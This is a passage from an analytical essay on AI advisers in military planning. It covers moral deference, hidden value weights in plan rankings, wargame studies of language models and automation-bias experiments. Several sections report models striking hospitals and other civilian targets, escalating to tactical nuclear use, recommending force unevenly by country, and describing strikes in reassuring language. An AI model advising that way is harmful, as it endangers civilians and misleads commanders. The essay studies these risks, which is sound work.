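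Orders have a further source of legitimacy. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. If so, an order can bind an officer because it comes from a government that citizens chose and can dismiss, even when the person who gave it knows less than she does. An AI adviser lacks that standing and would not gain it by being right more often.

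Orders can also leave more room for judgement than a machine's plan does. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process And Mission Command* quotes NATO's definition of mission command, a style in which superiors state what they want done without necessarily prescribing how. A battalion commander who must secure a hill still chooses the hour and the route, and most of the harm to civilians will depend on these choices. An AI-written plan can specify both. Klaus fears that software will send soldiers orders that specify routes, targets and methods in such detail that they will have few decisions left. Soldiers in an army that already commands this way would lose less discretion.

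Lawyers and staff officers are a harder comparison, because their advice has no democratic authority behind it either. A lawyer normally advises only on whether an attack is lawful, and the commander still has to decide whether to carry it out. The lawyer can also lose her job for bad advice. A commander can question a language model too, but its reply may not describe how it produced the recommendation. These are real differences, but only of degree. A commander who lets her lawyer decide what is right, as well as what is lawful, has lost as much ethical autonomy as one who lets a machine decide it. The objection therefore refutes the view that only machines cause this loss, but it does not show that the loss is harmless.

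### Taking someone's word on right and wrong

Philosophers discuss deference on moral questions under the name "moral testimony". Most people will take a stranger's word for the time of a train, but far fewer would conclude that eating meat is wrong merely because a friend said so. *A plea for moral deference* lists words philosophers have used for relying on such testimony, including "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

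In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) considers several explanations of what might be wrong with relying on moral testimony. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or testimony may be unable to transmit it. Deferring may damage a person's character. Or perhaps people should seek moral understanding instead. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* summarises Hills's account of moral understanding as a set of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions.

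The explanation from understanding fits military planning best. Suppose a planner knows that the day-long power cut would be wrong, but only because a reliable adviser told her. When the plan next week is to close a pumping station, she has no idea whether the same objection applies. She also cannot explain to her own staff why they must find another way to blind the radars. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* gives a further reason from Kant. Morality may require acting *because of* one's duty, and someone who spares the hospital only because she was told to does not meet this standard.

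The case for deferring is also good. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony yields knowledge at best and that understanding is worth more, but argues that something can be less than ideal without being bad, and that ignoring reliable testimony does not produce understanding either. This seems right. A commander who cannot see what is wrong with a plan, but hears from a reliable source that something is, should stop, and it would be a kind of vanity to carry on because she had not worked it out for herself.

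Some moral knowledge may also depend on experience. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's account cannot explain why first-personal experience matters so much to moral understanding. If such experience does matter, a planner who has never lived through a long power cut has reason to defer to a nurse who has. An AI adviser has no experience of this kind, and although it may have learned from what nurses wrote, the planner cannot tell whether its advice draws on their accounts or on someone else's guesses.

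Advisers can also inform moral judgement without asking anyone to defer to them. Landes and colleagues call this inspiration, as distinct from deference. In their example, Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point at the window so that she turns and sees the rain. Her knowledge depends on his reliability if she takes his word, but on her own eyes if she looks. Similarly, an AI adviser that marks the hospital and its generators on the map can help planners see for themselves what matters morally, even if the adviser has no moral insight. Landes and colleagues admit that people can learn in this way only what their own patience, knowledge and abilities allow. A planner with four minutes left may have to take the adviser's word or decide without its help.

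### An adviser that starts from the user's values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose a machine that would avoid much of this trouble by working from the user's own values. They start from the premise that people often fall short of their own standards. For example, someone who cares about the environment may throw her cup in the wrong bin because she does not know what the cup is made of. The user would state her principles, or answer questions from which the software could work them out. The software would then collect the relevant facts, such as the cup's material, and rank her options by how well they satisfy her principles. She would make the decision.

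The advice therefore always has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Giubilini and Savulescu claim that this would respect and even enhance autonomy. They think unwelcome advice would be useful too. Suppose the adviser tells a utilitarian to give half her income to charity. She might decide to give a third, or decide that she is not a utilitarian after all. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgements reflective equilibrium. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes the proposal as foundational for later work on such advisers.

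Such a machine would help a planner notice the hospital, and a ranked list would give her alternatives, but it might not leave the weighing of values to her. A planner who says she cares about civilians, her own soldiers and a quick end to the war has not said how much of one she would give up for another, which is the moral problem she faces. The software would have to infer those weights from her earlier answers. If she adopts its ranking without weighing the options herself, her decision rests on answers that may have been about cases unlike this one. Giubilini and Savulescu would also let people who do not know which principles apply choose a ready-made version, such as a Catholic one. Those users would be deferring to the experts who wrote it, though by their own choice.

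The proposal also does not extend to war. Giubilini and Savulescu would give the machine basic moral filters, including one against advising people to kill, and would warn users that it "cannot advise about how and when to kill". They suggest that more sophisticated software might one day recognise exceptions, such as killing someone who is about to blow up a building. Until then, the adviser could help plan an evacuation but not a raid. A planner also acts for a state and under its laws, so she is not free to follow her private values in planning the way she is in personal choices such as what to eat.

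### Extending the will and offloading it

Wood asks whether a machine carries out its user's will or replaces it. A *will-extending* system helps a person achieve something she has already decided on. She must understand the system well enough to foresee what it will do and to set sensible limits. Wood imagines a soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square. The soldier's autonomous weapon cannot reliably tell tanks from bulldozers, so he sends it at night, when bulldozers are unlikely to be out. The weapon chooses its targets without supervision, but Wood argues that it remains under meaningful human control because the soldier chose the purpose, place and time and accepted a known risk.

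A *will-offloading* system leads people to hand over decision-making itself, and Wood's typical example is AI decision support. The machine recommends first, so its output frames all the thinking that follows, and people come to trust it more than themselves. Wood writes that someone who simply defers to it "stops acting as an agent", even if every decision to strike is formally hers. A system that only gives advice may therefore take away more of a person's agency than a weapon that selects its own targets.

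Wood's comparison is a little unfair to advisers, because it sets a conscientious user of the weapon against a careless user of the adviser. An officer could carelessly launch the weapon on its default settings, while a conscientious planner could decide, before seeing any options, that the power must not stay off longer than the hospital's generators can run, and have the software search within that limit. The adviser would then extend her will as fully as the weapon extends the soldier's. Wood accepts that not all decision support is will-offloading and that design and training matter a great deal. The distinction is therefore better applied to uses than to machines, and one planner could use the same software to extend her will on one occasion and offload it on another.

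A planner can also hand over work without giving up her agency. Erler and Müller note that a calculator spares people the mathematics without improving their mathematical ability, and few people would say that an officer who uses one has lost any agency. Whether she keeps her ethical autonomy depends on whether the work she hands over includes the moral weighing.

### Four commanders

Four commanders who face the power cut show what the definition includes and excludes. The first reads the adviser's recommendation, a twenty-minute cut at four in the morning. She asks how long the generators will last, compares the plan with a longer cut and approves it unchanged. She has kept her ethical autonomy. Agreement alone is therefore no evidence that a commander has surrendered it, and counting how often commanders overrule the software would not distinguish her from one who approves every recommendation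 without thought. Asking her what would have changed her mind would be more informative.

Another commander approves the same plan unread because the adviser is usually right. The plan is good and the patients are safe, but she did not notice them, weigh anything or acquire a reason she could give anyone else, though she had the time and the power to refuse. On Raz's account, she would have a partial defence if she had tested the adviser on decisions like this one and deliberately settled which kinds to delegate, because she would have exercised moral judgement earlier, in setting that policy. Trusting the adviser because it is usually right is not such a policy, especially if its record comes from decisions about fuel and routes, and she must still answer for the decision.

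A third commander never takes a computer's advice. He rejects the twenty-minute power cut and orders his usual day-long one. No machine influenced him, but he has not exercised ethical autonomy, because he decided out of habit before considering the patients. The ability to refuse is only one of the five conditions. The verdict would change if he had reasons for his habit. For example, he might have distrusted such plans ever since an earlier system ignored a hospital's generators. If he can explain this when asked, and would listen to the answer, his distrust is part of his judgement, though he would still need a reason for leaving the power off all day.

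The hardest case is a commander who does everything well. Her screen shows cuts of six, twelve and twenty-four hours. The software also generated the twenty-minute cut, but dropped it because its score rewards every extra hour of darkened radar. She finds out about the hospital, thinks hard about the patients, chooses six hours and can explain why it is better than twelve. She could also refuse. But she never sees the twenty-minute cut, a real alternative that she would have preferred. Nothing in her behaviour reveals this, so an observer might well rate her the best of the four.

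A planner who chooses among three options selected by an AI system still does her own reasoning about those three, so *Who Holds the Reins?* goes too far when it claims that losing control over which choices one sees means losing control over reasoning itself. She does lose the chance to consider the plans the system left out, but she is not at fault unless she had reason to ask what was missing. Human staffs leave out plans too, and if any omission destroyed ethical autonomy, no commander would ever have had it.

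Whether the omission matters depends on the reason for it. If the aircraft could not have got through in twenty minutes, the short cut would not have been a real alternative, and she would have lost nothing by not seeing it. But the aircraft could have got through. The software dropped the plan because its scoring gave weight to radar and none to patients, so part of the moral weighing had been done before she saw the list. She could have found this out by asking which plans the software had dropped and by what rule, if somebody had kept a record of them.

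## The values contained in the advice

If the software that planned the power cut had included the hospital's patients in its score, somebody would still have had to decide how much weight to give them.

### Three plans and one weight

Suppose, to take an invented case, that an army has to capture a town and its AI adviser has worked out three plans. Plan A has a 0.85 chance of success and an expected toll of 40 civilian deaths. Plan B has a 0.80 chance and 15 expected deaths, and plan C a 0.70 chance and 2. The adviser ranks them by a formula:

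score = chance of success − w × expected civilian deaths

The weight w is a number that somebody chose when setting up the software. The table gives the scores for three values of it.

| Weight w | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.698 | A |
| 0.005 | 0.650 | 0.725 | 0.690 | B |
| 0.01 | 0.450 | 0.650 | 0.680 | C |

The forecasts are the same in every row, but the expected toll of the top-ranked plan falls from 40 deaths to 2 as w rises. Plan A has a 0.05 higher chance of success than plan B but 25 more expected deaths, so the two tie when 25w = 0.05, or w = 0.002. Plan B has a 0.10 higher chance of success than plan C but 13 more expected deaths, so those two tie when 13w = 0.10, or w is about 0.0077. Plan A ranks first when w is below 0.002, plan B when it is between the two values, and plan C when it is above 0.0077.

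Dividing 1 by w gives the number of expected deaths that would cancel out the difference between certain failure and certain success. That is 1,000 deaths at a w of 0.001, 200 at 0.005, and 100 at 0.01. Whoever sets w has therefore made a moral judgement about how many civilians the town is worth. That person may have been an engineer who had never heard of the town and only wanted the test rankings to look sensible. Better intelligence cannot replace this judgement, because even with perfect forecasts someone would still have to choose w.

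Planners make the same trade-off without a formula. A commander who picks plan B over both of the others is acting as if her own w lay between 0.002 and 0.0077. A written weight has an advantage over an unwritten one because people can argue about the number and check that it stays the same from day to day, but only if they know about it. A commander who approves plan B because it ranked first may believe that it is simply the best plan, without realizing that the ranking treats the town as worth 200 civilians.

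### Objectives, data, options and wording

The ranking involves moral choices beyond the value of w. The formula leaves out the army's own soldiers, the wounded and the town's water supply. COA-GPT's scoring rule left out civilians altogether, which amounts to setting w at zero, and plan A would then win. The definition of success also affects the ranking. If success means holding the town by Friday, plan C may have a lower chance only because it is slow. If the deadline were Sunday, its chance might rise to 0.80, and it would then beat plan B at any w above zero.

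Errors in the data, like a change in w, can change which plan ranks first. At a w of 0.005, plan B leads plan C by 0.035, equivalent to seven deaths. If refugees have moved into the town since the last count and plan B would really kill 23 people, plan C should have ranked first. The refugees missing from the data in effect have a weight of zero. Mislabelling people can be worse than omitting them. Klaus mentions reports from drone warfare that biased labelling and interpretation of data contributed to attacks on people largely because of their apparent tribal affiliation. If software counts such people as enemy fighters, killing them raises a plan's score.

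Filters remove options before the ranking starts. An instruction to discard any plan with less than a 0.75 chance of success deletes plan C, so plan B wins even at a w of 0.01. That adds 13 expected deaths, although the instruction sounds like a matter of competence. Losing plan B, the middle option, can add more. At a w of 0.003 plan B should win, but if the software has dropped it because somebody listed the boats as unavailable, plan A wins and expected deaths rise from 15 to 40.

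A ranked list also doesn't show how close the scores are. At a w of 0.0077, plans B and C differ by about one ten-thousandth of a point, but one of them is still ranked first. Describing the plans in words involves further judgements. "Likely to succeed, with moderate collateral effects" and "fails about one time in seven and kills about forty people" could both describe plan A. Calling forty deaths moderate is a value judgement, and when a language model writes the briefing, that judgement may come from the model.

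### Where the law does not fit a single score

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) sets out three rules from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that governs how armed forces may conduct attacks. Distinction requires armed forces to direct operations only against military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires planners to take all feasible steps to avoid, and in any event to minimise, civilian harm.

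The principle of distinction prohibits directing attacks at civilians, but the score treats their deaths only as a penalty that other gains can outweigh. Suppose that plan A's forty deaths come from shelling a market to draw out the garrison. The law forbids this whatever the chance of success, yet the penalty is the same 40w as it would be if the victims had died in an attack on a barracks next to their homes. Designers can have the software remove unlawful targets before it ranks anything, and they should. But whether a target is lawful can depend on its use. A bridge that carries both commuters and tanks is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage, so somebody still has to judge what counts as effective and definite.

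Proportionality looks more like a weighing, so a score fits it better. But a plan's chance of success differs from its military advantage. The chance of capturing the town could be 0.85 whether the town is the key to the whole front or hardly matters. A staff that uses one w throughout a campaign will accept the same number of deaths in both cases. The rule also covers injuries and damage to civilian property, which this formula omits. As for precaution, plan A scores higher at a w of 0.001, although plan B would spare 25 people and reduce the chance of success by five percentage points. A lawyer would ask why the staff passed over plan B, and its lower score would be a weak justification.

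Averages can also mislead. Plan C's two expected deaths could mean two people who will almost certainly die, or a 1% chance of hitting a shelter with 200 people inside. The formula gives both the same score, though a conscientious planner might judge them differently.

Klaus makes the more basic objection that soldiers expect to risk their lives under human commanders who weigh the consequences, and that an algorithm's cost-benefit analysis reduces them, and everyone else it covers, to data points. This seems right about letting a formula decide, but less so about using one to calculate deaths, because a commander shows no respect for forty people by declining to find out that a plan will kill them.

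In American practice, numerical thresholds have determined who must approve a strike, leaving the weighing to a person. Drawing on Gregory McNeal's synthesis of leaked documents and testimony, Drinkall reports that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill at least 30 civilians was classed as high-collateral and needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the threshold for urban strikes was reportedly 35. Setting these thresholds also required moral judgement, since 29 deaths would be serious too. But a strike that reached the threshold went to a more senior person, who could ask what it was for, whereas the formula with w settles the matter before anyone asks.

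### Language models and strikes on civilians

A language model that ranks the three plans has no w in its settings. Its tendencies come from the text it learned from and from further training, in which people typically rate its answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. The model will rank the plans even if nobody in this process considered what a civilian's life is worth in the capture of a town. Researchers could estimate its effective w by giving it many sets of plans with different figures and finding where its choice changes. The best-known tests are less precise, and record what models choose in simulated crises.

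*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two early studies, both from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Developers have since replaced those models.

Drinkall adapted Rivera's simulation to study targeting. In each simulation, six fictional nations, all run by the same model, went through a 14-turn crisis, and each nation chose three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included 15 strikes, with five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on what Drinkall calls dual-use targets, such as a railway station or a power plant. He ran 30 simulations with each of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1),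 ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 differ significantly in civilian strikes on both measures. GPT-4o differs significantly from LLaMA-3.1 only in how many simulations contained any civilian strike, and the differences in dual-use strikes could be due to chance. To estimate harm, Drinkall assigned each civilian and dual-use target a death toll based on three real attacks on targets of that kind, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average estimated toll per strike was 17.6 for Gemini-2.5 and 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1. Across all the models,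 the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

Drinkall also looked for regional bias and found little. The region made no significant difference to civilian strikes, but Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 attacked dual-use targets about one and a half times as often in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea, and Gemini-2.5 attacked them 1.8 times as often in the Middle East. With only ten simulations for each model and region, the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

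Six nations taking three actions each over 14 turns make 252 choices. A player who picked at random from the list would hit a civilian target about 42 times. Even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets less than a tenth as often, so the models were far from indifferent to harming civilians. But the right number of deliberate attacks on hospitals is zero, which is what a planner would expect from any human adviser. Drinkall had no human players to compare the models with, and he concedes that a list with so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. His measures also do not relate deaths to the chance of success, so they cannot give a value for w.

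Drinkall concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing a legal and moral risk profile. If so, a procurement office can unintentionally change the values in the advice a staff receives. The Pentagon probably changed those values when it ordered Claude off its classified networks in 2026, whichever model replaced Claude.

### Recommendations to governments

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tests models on strategy and is the benchmark closest to real advice. The researchers gave seven models two or three possible responses to a situation and asked which one a state should choose. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and the researchers swapped different countries into them to produce 66,473 questions. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies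 (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and from Scale AI, which sells the kind of specially trained military model that the study recommends.

In one scenario, a state has declared a border treaty void and wants to bring its neighbour back to the negotiating table. The model can recommend accepting the treaty or quickly occupying the disputed area, but not seeking arbitration or asking again. Some scenarios offered a middle option, which changed the advice. Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time when it had two options, but mostly recommended a threat of force when it had three. On intervention in other countries' affairs, a middle option made every model less likely to recommend the most forceful response, and generally less likely to recommend staying out.

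This is direct evidence that whoever writes the list of options affects what a model recommends, much as dropping plan B did in the example. The comparison is imperfect, because the escalation questions used 100 scenarios with two options and only 51 with three. Jensen and colleagues also cite research in which rewording a prompt without really changing its meaning led models to recommend different courses of action.

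The models differed most over escalation. Qwen2 72B and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended force significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain in more than half of the two-option cases, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The results were mostly the same when the researchers kept only the scenarios that all five countries shared. British and Chinese planners could therefore receive different advice from the same model about the same crisis. Jensen and colleagues suspect that the training data causes the differences between countries, possibly because it links a country's type of government to how it behaves.

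A later version of the study, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), adds a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, all eight models recommended more escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising China and Russia. This shows that the name of the country can change the advice, and a planner who sees only the advice for her own country could not notice this. The results don't show which advice was wrong, since the scenarios have no agreed right answers.

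### Nuclear crises

Of these studies, Payne's uses the newest models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced their intentions, then secretly chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received the options in words, without numbers to show which were more extreme.

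At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini 3 Flash chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a severe nuclear option short of all-out war, and the game escalated it under a rule that sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

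GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six games and won none. With one, it used them in all eight games and won six. Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave the model a habit of restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, but he says nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. If the pattern holds more widely, a staff could get more violent advice just by telling the adviser that it faces a deadline. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the results do not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

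On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 described several tactical nuclear strikes as a "controlled but decisive" move, "strictly limited to military targets". This was partly accurate, since GPT-5.2 explicitly avoided population centres, whereas Gemini 3 Flash threatened them in another game. But a tired commander could read those phrases and think the plan was cautious, and in this game the accident rule turned it into all-out war.

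The rules of the game explain part of the result. In general, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that conceded would usually have lost ground. The victory conditions did not count deaths, so w was zero again. Payne had also told the models that one of the leaders was unpredictable and had a high tolerance for risk. But the rules did not dictate how far each model went. Each model played both leaders and kept its own style, and GPT-5.2 continued to show restraint in games that it was losing because of it.

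### From simulations to advice for planners

The models in Payne's study played leaders, while those in Drinkall's played whole nations. A model that orders a nuclear strike in a game might advise a real general against one, because people in its training text write differently when advising than when playing a ruthless premier. Jensen and colleagues asked for recommendations but supplied the options, which a planning adviser usually has to draft itself. A model could therefore do well in all three studies and still fail to suggest the plan that spares the town.

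An AI adviser in military use would also have instructions, perhaps including the rules of engagement, and its developer might have retrained it on military doctrine. Jensen and colleagues think governments can shape a model's preferences in this way. Drinkall thinks it plausible that the risks would survive retraining, because entrenched biases are hard to remove. Neither study tested a model adapted for military use, so the disagreement is unresolved. Retraining would at least let people choose some of the priorities that would otherwise stay hidden in the model, but if the doctrine undervalues civilians, the retrained model's advice probably will too.

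The simulations are therefore poor evidence of how often a real adviser would recommend something terrible, but much better evidence that its recommendations are not neutral, since changing the model, the country named or the options offered could change the answer in the same crisis. This is enough to justify testing an adviser on the decisions it will be used for and comparing its answers with those of experienced officers to the same questions.

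It is unclear whether newer models give better advice, but the evidence does not suggest that the problem has gone away. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, written before the two presidents met in May 2026, describes a follow-up study of seven American and Chinese models in which DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time. The commentary does not identify which versions the researchers tested. It puts most of the blame on Chinese models, but reports that two American ones, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were about as escalatory as the Chinese Qwen2 in the original benchmark.

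A buyer also cannot rely on a developer's earlier results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the less escalatory models in the CSIS benchmark, but Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its appearances in Payne's games. Gemini-2.5 struck the fewest civilian targets in Drinkall's simulations, but Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. The tests also differed, so these contrasts do not show that either model family became more aggressive. But an army that picked a Gemini model in 2025 for its restraint would have had little reason to expect the same from the next one.

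## When planners defer to advice and when they reject it

An army can test an AI adviser thoroughly and still not know how its officers will use the advice. Officers can make two opposite errors. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, including when that output is wrong. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output when following it would have been better. Critics of military AI worry mostly about automation bias, but soldiers in experiments have shown less of it than many critics expected.

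*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the errors of automation bias into two kinds. Suppose an AI adviser checks draft plans for protected sites. A planner makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong guidance, such as by adding a school to her target list because the adviser labeled it a barracks. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the adviser gave no alert, such as by not looking for a clinic that it missed. Errors of omission are harder to catch because she has no recommendation to question.

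### How advice displaces judgement

Suppose a planner has to estimate how many civilians an attack on a town would kill. She would have said 40 based on the maps and the last census, but she first sees the AI adviser's estimate of 15. She thinks it looks low and raises it to 20. Psychologists call this anchoring. People who see a number first tend to adjust it too little, even when they distrust it. Because she disagreed with the AI, she will probably remember the estimate as her own, though it is much closer to the AI's figure than to the one she would have reached alone.

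Workload also limits how carefully planners can check advice. An officer with forty draft plans to check in an hour has ninety seconds for each, so she has to skip something however hard she works. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, trace automation bias to a kind of laziness in a mind that conserves effort wherever it can, which is unfair to an officer with so little time. Skipping checks is more tempting when the adviser is reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A planner who has found nothing wrong in two hundred plans has a good reason to check the next one less carefully, but she will then probably miss a plan that would cause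 serious harm, such as flooding a village.

Time pressure can also lead planners to defer to advice. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them, human judgement risks becoming procedural. An officer would still read and sign the plan, but no longer ask whether the attack is worth the harm it will cause. Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes how these systems affect people's responses to recommendations from how they affect the scale and speed of attacks. In a headquarters, these effects are hard to separate because staff who receive more recommendations have less time to consider each one.

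Planners can also mistake well-written AI advice for a record of human reasoning. A planner who does so will skip a check that she believes a colleague has already made. When a captain writes that he rejected the northern road because the bridge is weak, the sentence is evidence that somebody looked at the bridge. A language model can write the same sentence when nobody has looked, because staff papers are full of sentences like it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions models that cite a nonexistent article and attribute it to a real author.

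Software can also argue for its recommendation. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A commander with a staff around her may be harder to persuade than a potential donor. She also doesn't lose autonomy just by changing her mind in response to a good argument. But a skilled advocate can make a good case for a bad plan, and if the system could have argued just as well for a different plan, the commander learns little from finding its case convincing.

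Finally, deferring can spare a commander some guilt. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe *moral buffering*, people's tendency to make decisions that reduce their own guilt or shame, often without noticing it. A commander who chose the route herself may feel guilty about the people who died along it, but if she followed the adviser, she can share the blame with the people who decided to use the adviser. She therefore has a reason to defer even when she suspects the advice is wrong.

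### The West Point experiment

The most direct test of military automation bias was based on a survey of civilians. In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn asked 1,000 adults in each of nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of an AI or a human analyst. Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

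Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten timed rounds, five easy and five hard, with either seven or ten seconds for each. In each round, they gave an answer and then usually received a recommendation, which was randomly right or wrong, from a supposed teammate. They could then keep or change their answer. The teammate was either an AI or a human analyst, and was described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in testing.

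Kahn and colleagues measured bias using only the easy rounds with AI advice, in which the picture showed everything needed for a correct answer.

| Measure | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias, share of trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Algorithm aversion, share of trials | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Modelled rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

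The first and last rows both measure automation bias, but they divide by different totals. The first appears to count errors as a share of all the easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and this error was impossible. The last comes from a statistical model of only the trials in which the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong about half the time, so the last figure is about twice the first. Counting only trials with wrong advice gives 20 errors in roughly 258 trials (7.8%) and 143 in roughly 796 (18.0%). These rates are close to the model's, which adjust for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in it. The last row is more useful to an army that wants to know what its officers will do when the AI is wrong. On this task, the cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve.

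The aversion figures are much less informative. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, 229 cases of aversion would mean that they rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. That is hard to believe, and the way the study defines aversion probably explains it. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the participant changed her answer to match it, so a cadet who was already right and kept her answer when the AI agreed seems to count as having rejected good advice. They say they looked for advice that contradicted the first answer, but 516 is almost exactly the number of easy AI-advised trials the full design should have produced, so most of the 229 cases were probably agreement. Kahn and colleagues also concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. Their findings that aversion was far more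 common than automation bias in both groups, and that cadets and civilians were equally averse, are therefore unreliable.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a teammate described as thoroughly tested as for one described as still in testing, while the civilians barely distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the descriptions were accurate, but in the experiment the two teammates were wrong equally often. In a real headquarters, the description may come from the company that sold the software. Neither group responded significantly differently to AI and human teammates, so some of what the study calls automation bias may be a readiness to take advice from anyone.

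Kahn and colleagues attribute the cadets' better performance to their training and greater knowledge of AI, but say they cannot prove it. Among the 9,000 civilians, Horowitz and Kahn had found that people with the least background in AI leaned slightly against its advice, people with a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. If this is right, a short introductory course could lead officers to rely on AI too much. But only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the finding about people with the most background rests mostly on self-reported familiarity and experience with AI. In the comparison with the cadets, background in AI had no significant effect on errors, though the statistical model allowed only for a steady effect in one direction and could have missed a curve.

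The two surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues reply, correctly, that recognising an aircraft is no harder or easier than it was in 2022, but people's willingness to believe an AI may well have changed. The civilians were right in only 52% of practice rounds, barely better than chance, whereas the cadets were right in 77%, so the civilians had good reason to take advice. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly.

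The study omits much of what planners face. The participants were cadets with an average age of about 22, and they had no campaign to run or superior waiting for an answer. They gave their own answer before seeing any advice, so the advice could not anchor it, whereas a planner often sees the adviser's plan first. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the design could not detect errors of omission. The task also involved no moral choice, because participants had to judge only whether the aircraft was friendly, not whether to fire at it.

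### Shooting decisions in Australia

An Australian experiment came closer to a moral decision. In 2024 researchers in Canberra showed 81 trainee officers films from the viewpoint of a gunner operating a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger appears, carrying a rifle or a camera in one series of films and a gun or a phone in the other. The trainees had to decide whether to shoot, and their orders allowed it only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some films had labels imitating those of an object-recognition AI, and some of these labels were wrong.

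The first 54 trainees saw clear films, and the labels did not significantly affect whether they decided correctly. The researchers suspected that the trainees could see too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the films for another 27. The labels still made no significant difference. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the ethical alarm about such tools is premature and some of the optimism may be unfounded.

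The object in the stranger's hands mattered far more, especially the camera, which had an unusual shape. In the clear films, with a stranger in uniform and a wrong label, the researchers' model gives a 94% chance of a correct decision if he held a rifle and 32% if he held the camera. In the blurred films, the figures were 87% and 20%. So the trainees usually shot the person with the camera, which fits badly with the paper's remark that they tended to hesitate before pulling the trigger. They badly needed help in these films, but correct labels did not detectably help them.

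The result is weaker evidence that labels have no effect at all. In the blurred films of a person with a rifle, the model's rate of correct decisions is 90% with a right label, 87% with a wrong one and 70% with none. With only 27 trainees, even the 17-point gap between a wrong label and no label could be due to chance. The trainees reported that labels influenced them more when they could see less. In 45% of the answers about wrong labels in the blurred films, they said that the label had affected their decision negatively.

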